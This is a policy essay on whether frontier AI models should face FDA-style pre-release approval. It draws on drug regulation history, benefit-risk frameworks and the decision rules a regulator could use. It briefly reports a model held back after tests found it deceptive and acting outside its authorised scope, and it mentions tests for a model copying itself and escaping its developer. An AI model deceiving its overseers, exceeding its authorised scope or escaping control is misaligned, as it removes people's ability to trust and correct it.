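# Mandatory AI Model Testing and the FDA Drug Approval Model: Transparency, Independence and Breadth of Tests

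## Drug approval and why AI testing is compared with it

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medicines, has reviewed the company's test results and approved the drug. American developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models need no such approval. They test their own models, sometimes with outside help, and decide when to release them. Since about 2017, lawyers, researchers, politicians and the heads of AI companies have argued that the most powerful models should go through something like drug approval, an idea usually called an "FDA for AI".

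People who call for an "FDA for AI" mean very different things by it. Some want a government body that can stop a model from reaching the public. Others want someone to test the model before release but say little about what should happen if the results are bad. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complained that the debate had so far relied mostly on "vague metaphors". That seems right, and the remedy is to describe exactly what the FDA does.

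### Approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, call the FDA's method "approval regulation". They define it as regulation in which a firm must test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. A city that sells business licences for a fee doesn't meet this definition because it requires no test. Neither does a government that makes firms run tests and file the results but lets them sell the product whatever the results are.

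Tying approval to testing changes how firms behave. The regulator probably sets a higher standard for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would, and runs them the way the regulator prefers. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so even a rich company will soon seek the same agency's approval for another drug and has good reason to protect its reputation there. Carpenter and Ezell add that the main cost of the system is the experiments, not the agency's final decision.

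Three other kinds of rule often pass for approval regulation in arguments about AI.

- **Disclosure.** The firm must tell the government or the public something. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers of certain large models report safety test results to the government. Officials could read the results, but the duty to report gave them no veto over release.
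- **Conformity assessment.** Someone checks the product against written standards before it goes on sale. The European Union's AI Act takes this route for AI systems in uses that it classes as high-risk. The check comes before the sale, so it looks a lot like approval. But for most of these systems the provider does the checking itself, and no official weighs the evidence and decides.
- **Liability.** The firm sells what it likes, and people whom the product harms can sue. Fear of damages may make the firm careful, but the court only hears about the product once somebody has been hurt.

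Libertarian critics of AI licensing tend to argue that liability and self-regulation would be enough. They may be right about AI, but Carpenter and Ezell reply that the choice is rarely exclusive. In many fields, including medicine, they note, approval regulation operates alongside other forms of control, so an argument for one does not by itself rule out the other.

### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

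Suppose a company has a pill that might lower blood pressure. If the company runs the trials and applies for approval, drug law calls it the sponsor, even if another firm discovered the molecule.

The sponsor first tests the drug on animals to see whether it is toxic and to find a reasonable dose to try in people. It then applies to test the drug on people by filing an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal results, the manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days. Because the agency now knows that the drug exists and that someone is testing it, it is much harder for a sponsor to run trials in private and report only the ones that went well.

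Human trials come in phases:

1. In Phase I the sponsor gives the pill to a small group, usually healthy volunteers, to check for basic toxicity.
2. In Phase II it gives the pill to patients with high blood pressure, perhaps a few hundred, to look for side effects and for signs that the pill works.
3. In Phase III it runs large controlled trials, often with thousands of patients, comparing the pill with a placebo or an existing treatment. The trials that supply the main evidence for approval are known as pivotal trials.

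The sponsor pays for and runs all this, mostly through hospitals and doctors under contract. The FDA comments on the trials' design and can halt them if patients seem to be in danger. It sees results on roughly the same schedule as the sponsor, according to Carpenter and Ezell, though in less detail.

If the trials go well, the sponsor submits the results and its manufacturing data in a new drug application. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists review the application, and inspectors visit factories, but the agency does not repeat the trials. The sponsor produces the evidence under rules that the agency shapes, and the agency judges it. Anyone proposing an FDA for AI therefore has to say whether the new agency would run tests itself or only review the results of tests run by others.

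When the FDA approves the pill, it does so for an indication, meaning a particular disease and group of patients. Approval comes with a label that sets out the uses, doses and warnings. The sponsor proposes the wording based on the trials, and the FDA checks it during the review. If the FDA rejects the pill, the sponsor can run more trials and apply again.

After approving a drug, the FDA often orders further studies, known as Phase IV or postmarketing trials. It also collects reports of adverse events (harm that appears after someone takes the drug), inspects plants and searches medical databases. It can change the label or take the drug off the market. This oversight is weaker than the review before approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later sponsors had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out postmarketing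 studies. Once a drug is on sale, the agency has much less it can withhold to make sponsors comply.

### What Congress changed in 1938 and 1962

In 1937 more than a hundred Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid antibacterial medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent and never tested the mixture for safety. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. For the first time, companies had to file an application with the FDA containing evidence that a new drug was safe, but they did not have to show that it worked.

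The 1938 Act also let an application take effect automatically after sixty days unless the FDA objected, though the agency could extend the period. If the FDA was slow, short of staff or unsure, the drug went on sale.

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in West Germany. Frances Oldham Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, thought the safety evidence was thin. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application.

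The company's tests had not revealed the birth defects, and Kelsey's early worry was nerve damage. The power to refuse approval delayed the drug long enough for reports of birth defects to arrive from countries that had allowed it. Even that delay happened only because one stubborn official found a way around default approval. Meanwhile, Richardson-Merrell had handed out tablets to doctors across the United States in the name of research, for which the law then required no permission.

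President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments on October 10, 1962. They required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could go on sale, whereas previously a drug could be sold unless the agency objected. The amendments also gave the agency more control over experiments on people.

Describing a proposal for AI testing as "like the FDA" is ambiguous because the FDA's own rules have changed. Under the 1938 rules, a company had to show that its drug was safe, and it could sell the drug unless the agency objected. Under the 1962 rules, the company must also show that the drug is effective, and it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. Some proposals for AI resemble the 1938 rules, and others resemble the 1962 rules.

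### How developers test frontier models now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Carpenter and Ezell describe these models as costly to develop, usable for many tasks, open to misuse, and capable of causing society-wide harm. Lawmakers need measurable criteria, so they usually rely on the amount of computation used to train the model and the size of its developer, the company that trains and releases it. For example, the AI company Anthropic proposed rules in June 2026 that would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

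Before release, the developer runs evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, and include trained refusals, filters and restricted access. One evaluation might measure whether the model can help someone break into a computer network. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to draw out harmful or unwanted behaviour. The developer may also let in a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that runs its own tests. An auditor checks whether the developer did what it claims or what the law requires, and may run no tests at all. The developer then usually publishes a system card, a document describing the tests, risks and safeguards, and puts the model on sale. By then its own staff may have been using the model for some time, which is called internal deployment. After release,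 the developer monitors the model for misuse and faults, which roughly corresponds to the FDA's adverse event reports.

AI developers decide whether to release their own models. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* recounts that in late September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back a new model after tests found that it was deceptive and acted outside its authorised scope. That was presumably the right decision, but OpenAI made it on its own evidence and could have released the model without a regulator's agreement. This arrangement is closer to drug regulation before 1938 than to any system since, although AI developers also have some disclosure duties.

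### From "an FDA for algorithms" to Hinton

The proposal to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs predates ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the effects of AI on society, dates it to 2017 and collected many of the early versions. The lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* that complex drugs resemble algorithms whose workings nobody can see, and that the FDA's past crises were a fair guide to the ones algorithms would cause. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell liked the FDA's strict regulation of medicines and looser regulation of nutritional supplements, and wanted an AI regulator with similar trigger points so that most code would escape close review.

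The idea reached Congress in May 2023, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a well-known critic of the industry, asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment ...". He didn't say who would act if the risks outweighed the benefits, though an FDA-like regime would presumably be able to refuse approval. Because he mentioned benefit, his proposal is closer to the 1962 drug law, which required proof that a drug works, than to the 1938 law, which required only evidence of safety.

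The most explicit demand for a power to refuse approval came from industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same hearing that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for work above a certain scale of capabilities. He also wanted independent audits and "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the open internet. Markus Anderljung and colleagues soon made a similar case in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggesting a government licence for wide deployment and possibly for development too. A drug regulator likewise controls both experiments and sales. They cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported FDA-style pre-approval for certain AI systems.

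Opposition formed just as fast. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing, along with the other rules then under discussion, a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Their objection applies most strongly to the power to refuse a license. A rule that only required developers to test their models and report the results would cost them money and cause some embarrassment, but would not keep a product off the market.

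In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe before sale*, the first long attempt to work out the details of FDA-style oversight for AI. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote it, explained their proposal in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *An FDA for AI?*. They wanted closer oversight for riskier and newer products, continuous contact between developer and regulator, and wide access to information, while leaving room for innovation. The burden of proof was central to the proposal. Dunlop said that a drug company has to convince the FDA, whereas Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that had secured early access to new models, had to find the dangers itself. He wanted approval gates that a developer could pass only by satisfying the regulator. He thought the gates would also educate the regulator, since the FDA built up its expertise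 that way.

Stein and Dunlop favoured a central body for general-purpose models, with existing regulators handling applications in their own fields. They did not want a copy of the FDA, and Stein saw no need for an agency with 18,000 staff. Stein also conceded that the FDA's method works mainly for risks that show up in clinical trials.

The AI Now Institute considered the question in 2024 and was more ambivalent. It saw the appeal of making companies vet their systems before release instead of after. But it worried that approval would become "check-box certification", that enforcement under existing law would get less attention, and that the industry might capture its regulator. It asked whether an FDA for AI is a good idea and which legal powers a government would need to regulate AI effectively.

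On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which risky new models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that the concern was cyberattacks on business and government networks, with Anthropic's Mythos model as the example. Hassett's proposal was therefore narrower than his words suggest, since taken literally they describe a general power to refuse release. He mentioned safety but not benefit. He also spoke of "possibly an executive order", and one followed in June.

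That June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred the Federal Aviation Administration to the FDA as the example to follow. But the FAA must also certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, so Anthropic's draft bill is a better guide to what the company would accept. According to Baker Botts's summary, developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and outside evaluators would review them regularly. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge. Unless it did, the developer could release the model. The 1938 drug law also allowed release by default,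 but the bill would make it much harder for the government to object.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require the government to approve qualifying advanced models before they are deployed, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, then took up the comparison with drug approval. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of his podcast interview of October 6, he had heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators and found it convincing. Entrepreneur quotes him as saying on the podcast, "You have to convince the FDA." He guessed that this takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and said a process like that "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Under such a process, the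 regulator could refuse approval unless the developer convinced it.

He went further in a November interview with the Guardian, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, saying that companies should give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He cited thalidomide as proof that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it". That is a fair account of what happened in West Germany. In the United States, the FDA had still not approved the drug when news of the birth defects arrived, so the episode supports his argument more strongly than he suggested. But "more good than harm" is also a much more demanding standard than Hassett's "proven safe", because a developer would need evidence of benefit to weigh against the risks, which red teaming doesn't produce.

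## How the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks

Hinton's test for AI models, "more good than harm", is close to the one the FDA applies to drugs. Since 1962 a new drug has had to be both safe and effective for the uses on its label. No drug is harmless, so a sponsor shows that its drug is safe by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks, as the FDA explains in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), its guidance for drug companies.

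A chemotherapy drug can poison healthy cells and still count as safe for people whose cancer would otherwise kill them, but the same drug would be unsafe as a headache remedy.

### Substantial evidence

To meet the separate legal test for effectiveness, the sponsor must supply "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) lists the features that make a trial adequate, all of which help to rule out other explanations for a drug's apparent effect.

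Patients' blood pressure may fall after they start a new drug even if the drug doesn't work. It might have fallen anyway, or because they expected the drug to work, or a doctor hoping for a good result might have read the gauge too low. So investigators compare these patients with a control group. They usually assign people to the groups at random, hide from patients and doctors who is getting the drug, and decide in advance which outcome to measure and which statistical method to use.

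"Substantial" describes the evidence, not the size of the effect. A sponsor can prove convincingly that a drug works even if its effect is small. This is one reason the FDA calls proof of effectiveness "necessary but not sufficient" for approval. The more dangerous the drug, the larger and more certain its benefit may have to be.

### Is one trial now enough?

The statute uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA for decades took to mean two trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking good in one trial by luck, its chance of doing so in two independent trials is about 1 in 1,600. A second trial also guards against mistakes specific to one protocol or group of hospitals. In 1997 Congress amended the law so that the FDA could accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on how the drug works in the body, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence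 Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026).

In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and his deputy Vinay Prasad went further. BioPharma Dive reported that they announced in the New England Journal of Medicine that they were ending the "two-trial dogma" and would generally require only one pivotal trial. They argued that better technology now lets sponsors put their effort into a single high-quality trial.

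Two FDA officials made the one-trial announcement in a journal article, which bypasses the agency's formal process for issuing guidance, and both have since left the agency. Some of the trade press treated the announcement as a change in the rules. BioSpace's *HHS debuts 'unprecedented' initiative to 'restore American leadership' in clinical trials* describes the FDA as having "officially pivoted" in February. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, DeGette (2026) told a House hearing in July that she had complained to the FDA about policy being made through journal articles, and that the agency had replied that the announcements she asked about were not FDA policy. According to Mondaq, the FDA's letter was about an earlier article by the same two officials, so it casts doubt on the one-trial announcement only by implication.

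The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 offers sponsors two ways to rely on one trial. They can add strong confirmatory evidence from elsewhere, or produce a "highly persuasive" result, such as a clear effect on survival, and support it with data from earlier phases. The FDA marks the draft "Not for implementation", and no final version seems to have appeared. Mondaq reads the draft as treating one trial as a routine path to approval without explicitly making it the default.

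The one-trial default is not in force as a rule, but that may matter less than it seems because the law already permits approval based on one trial. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, suspected that the announcement would change little. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined all the novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. The average was much higher, as his database holds 6,763 studies for a few hundred drugs. The FDA no longer always demands two large trials.

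### The framework, row by row

In 2012 Congress told the FDA to use a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, but did not change the criteria for approval. The resulting framework is a short table with four rows and a closing section for the overall judgement. Reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in the other.

FDA reviewers first record how severe the condition is, whom it affects, how it progresses and what it does to patients' daily lives. Doctors may not know how a rare disease develops without treatment, and the reviewers record that too.

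Reviewers then consider how well current treatments work and which patients they don't help. These include non-drug treatments and drugs that doctors prescribe for unapproved uses. High blood pressure already has many well-understood treatments, so a new pill for it would have to be very safe. Reviewers will tolerate much more risk in a drug for patients who have no remaining treatment options.

For the benefit row, reviewers ask what kind of effect the drug has, how large it is, how long it lasts and whether some patients gain much more than others. They report the estimated effect with a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with the trial data. The interval doesn't capture some uncertainties. For example, the sponsor may have left older patients out of the trial, or measured something that patients don't much care about.

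The last row covers risk and risk management. Reviewers record how severe each harm is, how often it occurs, whether it is reversible and how sure they are that the drug causes it. The evidence here tends to have large gaps, because most trials are too small to reveal rare harms and too short to reveal ones that are slow to appear. Reviewers also consider how the FDA could manage the risk, such as by putting a boxed warning on the label, ordering more studies after approval or restricting who may prescribe the drug. They give less weight to a plan to monitor patients if nobody has tested whether the monitoring works.

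The FDA calls its framework "structured" and "qualitative", and no formula turns the rows into a decision. The framework probably has to be qualitative, because a fatal infection and a month of blurred vision have no common unit, and any numerical conversion between them would itself be a value judgement. Two competent reviewers can therefore fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions, though a reader can at least see which row they disagree about.

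The FDA approves a drug for a specific use, called an indication, because the drug's benefits and the tolerable level of risk depend on who takes it and why. If the benefits outweigh the risks only in some patients, the FDA can approve the drug for just those patients. It weighs benefits and risks for the intended patients as a group, so it sometimes refuses a drug that some individuals would take knowing the risks. For some drugs, it also considers harm to other people, such as the risk that someone other than the patient will misuse opioid painkillers or swallow them by accident.

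### Natalizumab, 2004 to 2006

In relapsing multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres. Patients have attacks, called relapses, of numbness, weakness or lost vision, and many become permanently disabled. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, makes it harder for immune cells to enter the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004.

In February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales after two patients in a trial developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare, often fatal viral infection of the brain that has no cure. Investigators then found a third case, in a patient who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Two of the three patients died.

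The FDA hadn't yet adopted its table, but the evidence it faced in early 2006 fits the rows well.

| Row | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Repeated relapses and often lasting disability, usually starting in young adults | The course varies greatly between patients |
| Current treatments | Interferons and glatiramer, which cut relapses by about a third | No trial had compared natalizumab with them directly |
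| Benefit | 0.23 relapses per patient a year, against 0.73 on placebo; disability worsened in 17 percent of patients over two years, against 29 percent | Whether the effect lasts beyond two years |
| Risk and risk management | Three PML cases among 3,116 trial patients, or about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months | Whether the risk grows with time, and whether monitoring would catch PML early enough |

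The benefit figures come from a trial that Polman and colleagues reported in 2006, and the PML estimate comes from a review by Yousry and colleagues the same year. For every 1,000 patients who take the drug for 18 months, these figures imply about 750 fewer relapses than on placebo and about one case of PML. The comparison with placebo overstates natalizumab's benefit, since most of these patients would otherwise have taken an older drug. Compared with a drug that cuts relapses by a third, natalizumab would prevent closer to 400 relapses. The PML estimate was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 cases per 1,000.

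The balance still favoured bringing the drug back. Multiple sclerosis was disabling people whom existing treatments had not helped, and natalizumab reduced both relapses and lasting disability. All three PML patients had also taken other drugs that act on the immune system, so giving natalizumab alone might lower the risk. In March 2006 the FDA's outside advisers heard from patients who wanted the drug despite the danger, and voted 12 to 0 for its return.

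The FDA agreed in June, with conditions. It recommended natalizumab mainly for patients who had done badly on other treatments, and it allowed sales only through a restricted distribution programme. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to enrol, and staff had to ask patients about new symptoms before each infusion.

No cases of PML had appeared in Polman's trial, which is unsurprising. The trial gave natalizumab to 627 patients, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000, a group that size has about a 53 percent chance of having no cases. Years of use after the drug's return showed that the risk to individual patients varied widely around that average. By 2012, the FDA estimated the risk at about 11 in 1,000 for patients who had antibodies to the virus, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. For patients without the antibodies,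 it was far below 1 in 1,000.

Thalidomide came back in a similar way. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, under a programme that required pregnancy tests and contraception. In 2007 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to demand such programmes, now called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies. They suit drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks only under supervision. They take up doctors' time, and they work only if the programme can check everyone who handles the drug.

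### Harmful approvals and harmful delays

While natalizumab was off the market, some patients had relapses that it would have prevented. Nobody can identify those patients, whereas medical journals describe each of the three PML patients individually.

The FDA is more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. People harmed by a drug can point to it and to the officials who approved it, whereas patients who die waiting for a drug seem to have died only of their disease. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals but had never investigated a failure to approve a drug. Officials who want to avoid criticism therefore have a reason to ask for another trial.

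In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by this caution. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* he compared the years before and after the 1962 amendments. The number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from just over 40 a year to about 16. A model he fitted to the earlier years predicted no such fall, so he attributed it to the amendments. He then checked whether the amendments had reduced the money wasted on ineffective drugs. If doctors had been prescribing such drugs before 1962, he reasoned, they should have stopped as they gained experience with them, and he found little sign of that. He concluded that the amendments hurt patients about as much as a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

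The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. This gap became known as the "drug lag".

Peltzman's critics pointed out that the fall in new drugs began before 1962 and happened in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had not copied the American rules. On that comparison, regulation perhaps doubled the cost of developing a new drug, which is a serious increase but much less than the whole decline.

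Counting new drugs also gives a useless drug the same weight as a good one. The 1962 law required the FDA to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, so doctors had apparently been prescribing many drugs that didn't work. Some of the drugs that Americans were missing also turned out to be dangerous. Critics of the FDA often cited practolol, a British heart drug that they thought could save thousands of American lives a year, until it proved to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining.

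The lag has since disappeared, partly because drug companies have paid fees for faster reviews since 1992. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that about 64 percent of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe between 2001 and 2010 reached Americans first.

Vioxx is the standard example of the opposite error. The FDA approved this Merck painkiller in 1999, mainly for arthritis. It relieved pain about as well as older drugs and was easier on the stomach. In 2000 a trial of some 8,000 patients confirmed that it was easier on the stomach, but 0.4 percent of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, which would have helped to settle whether Merck was right.

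The FDA got the heart risk onto Vioxx's label only in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after its trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps found that patients taking it had roughly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events as patients on placebo. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is an extrapolation, but the harm would be disastrous even if the true number were a tenth as large.

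What happened after the initial approval was arguably worse than the approval itself. By 2000 there was strong evidence of a problem, but the drug was already on sale, and until 2007 the FDA had to negotiate label changes with the manufacturer because it couldn't order them. Experts disagreed even after the facts were known. In February 2005 an advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could go back on the market, but Merck never brought it back.

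### Accelerated approval

In October 1988 about a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Television viewers could see the people harmed by delay, who usually go unseen. The agency had already begun to loosen its rules for deadly diseases, and in 1992 it created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions.

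Normally a sponsor has to show that its drug improves how patients feel or function, or how long they live. Under accelerated approval it can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict those outcomes. For HIV the surrogate was a count of immune cells, and for many cancers it is tumour shrinkage. The sponsor must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* notes that such drugs often reach the market after a single pivotal trial. Natalizumab received accelerated approval in 2004, based on one year of data from trials that were meant to last two.

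A drug can improve a surrogate and still kill patients. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. When researchers later ran a large placebo-controlled trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Disputes about surrogates continue, most famously over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 because it reduced plaque in the brain.

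Accelerated approval has brought patients some very good drugs years early, including treatments for HIV and the leukaemia drug imatinib. Its weak point is the confirmatory trial. A sponsor whose drug is already on sale has little to gain from a trial that might end those sales, and patients have less reason to join one when they can get the drug from their doctor. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that sponsors hadn't finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since the programme began. Many of these approvals were recent, so an unfinished trial wasn't necessarily a problem, but 35 of the trials had run past their planned completion dates.

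Finished trials also often fail to show that a drug extends or improves patients' lives. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, in some cases based on another surrogate.

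Withdrawing a drug whose confirmatory trial has failed can take years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth, based partly on a surrogate endpoint. In 2019 a much larger trial found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer fought it and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress shortened the withdrawal procedure and let the FDA require a sponsor to start its confirmatory trial before approval.

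## How benefits and risks could be weighed for an AI model

The FDA's table starts with a disease and a group of patients, but a general-purpose AI model has no set purpose or group of users. One customer may use it to draft letters and another to look for security flaws in a bank's software, and the developer usually makes no specific promises to either. Anyone weighing the model's benefits and risks therefore has to decide what it is for, what to compare it with and what would show that it works.

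### Filling in the rows for a model

Regulators could review applications instead of models. A program that reads mammograms has a purpose, a group of patients and an existing alternative, so a reviewer could use the rows of the FDA's benefit-risk framework almost unchanged. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo from a meeting of experts, favours this level of review. The memo warns that listing the underlying model's possible harms in advance may be intractable. But reviewing only applications would miss some dangerous abilities of the underlying model. If the model can break into computer networks, a criminal can use it for that without any application for a regulator to review.

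A regulator could approve a capability for a group of users under stated safeguards, much as the FDA approves a drug for an indication. For example, it could approve finding unknown flaws in software for security teams whose identity the developer has checked. Only dangerous capabilities would need their own approvals. Others, such as translation, tutoring and letter-writing, could share one.

Where a drug reviewer considers existing treatments, an AI reviewer would consider the models already available and ordinary tools that do the same job. This comparison is less reliable than it is for drugs because no regulator has approved the models already on sale. If one developer recklessly releases a model, every other developer can cite it as the baseline. The baseline also changes every few months.

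The effectiveness row is the hardest to fill because makers of general-purpose systems rarely make testable claims. It is easier to fill when there is a specific claim, as with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*, OpenAI said the model had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in an operating system's core that could let an attacker gain extra privileges, and two previously unknown ones in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Google had fixed one of the two.

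That is real evidence of benefit, though it comes from the seller. Finding flaws is also a surrogate endpoint, since a flaw must be repaired before anyone is protected. A better trial would give the model to a random half of a group of security teams and compare the number of successful break-ins at the two halves' organisations over the following year.

### Who should have to show the benefits?

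Any AI system might do some harm, so a regulator has to ask whether its benefits are larger. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, clear evidence of specific benefits is missing. The institute's proposal would require developers to explain how their system works, what problem it addresses and what good it does. Revenue and growth would not be enough to show benefit. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts such explanations with "breezy assertions that AI is inherently innovative".

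Its best argument is that the buyer of an AI system is often not the person it affects. Employers, police forces and banks use AI on other people. A bank may be satisfied with a system that screens loan applications even if its mistakes harm applicants, so strong sales to banks are weak evidence that applicants are better off.

One objection to requiring developers to prove a model's benefits before release is that nobody, including the developer, knows in advance what a general-purpose model is good for. People find out by using it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic trade-offs. He also thinks society will discover new kinds of work by experimenting with AI in as many ways as possible. Requiring proof of each benefit would give no weight to uses nobody had thought of, and those may turn out to be most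 of the model's value.

This objection seems right for ordinary uses. A programmer can see within minutes whether a model's code runs, whereas a patient can't tell whether a pill has prevented a stroke. That is one reason American doctors kept prescribing so many useless drugs before 1962. The objection is much weaker when the model affects people other than the buyer, or when the capability is dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be to require proof of benefit only when a developer wants to release a model that carries serious risk, because the benefit would have to justify that risk.

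### Three decision rules

Once the evidence is in, the regulator still needs a rule for turning it into a decision. Three are in circulation:

- **Risk ceiling.** The regulator refuses any model whose risk exceeds a fixed level, however useful the model is.
- **Marginal risk.** The regulator considers only how much risk the model adds to the risk from models that people can already get.
- **Full benefit-risk weighing.** The regulator compares the added risk with the added benefit, as the FDA does for a drug.

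Suppose a developer has built a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. The figures here are invented. Analysts estimate a 3 in 1,000 chance that criminals will use the model within a year for an attack costing $100 billion. The risk ceiling is 1 in 1,000, and the marginal-risk rule allows an increase of 0.5 in 1,000.

If no comparable model is available, the whole risk is new, and the expected harm is $300 million. Security teams could use the model to repair flaws, a benefit worth $2 billion. If a rival already sells a nearly identical model, most of the criminals would have used that one anyway, so the new model adds only 0.2 in 1,000 to the chance of an attack, or $20 million in expected harm. But the security teams also have the rival's model, so the new one is worth only an extra $10 million to them.

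| Rule | No comparable model available | Nearly identical model already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | Refuse | Refuse |
| Marginal risk | Refuse | Release |
| Full weighing | Release | Refuse |

Each rule has a drawback in this example. Enforcing the ceiling against only the newcomer adds very little safety while the rival's model is on sale. The marginal-risk rule lets risk accumulate. Ten releases in a row could each add 0.4 in 1,000 and pass, bringing the total to four times the ceiling. Full weighing depends on an estimate of benefits, which the developer has a strong incentive to inflate. It also treats a small chance of a $100 billion disaster as equivalent to a certain loss of $300 million, and the people the disaster would harm may reasonably disagree.

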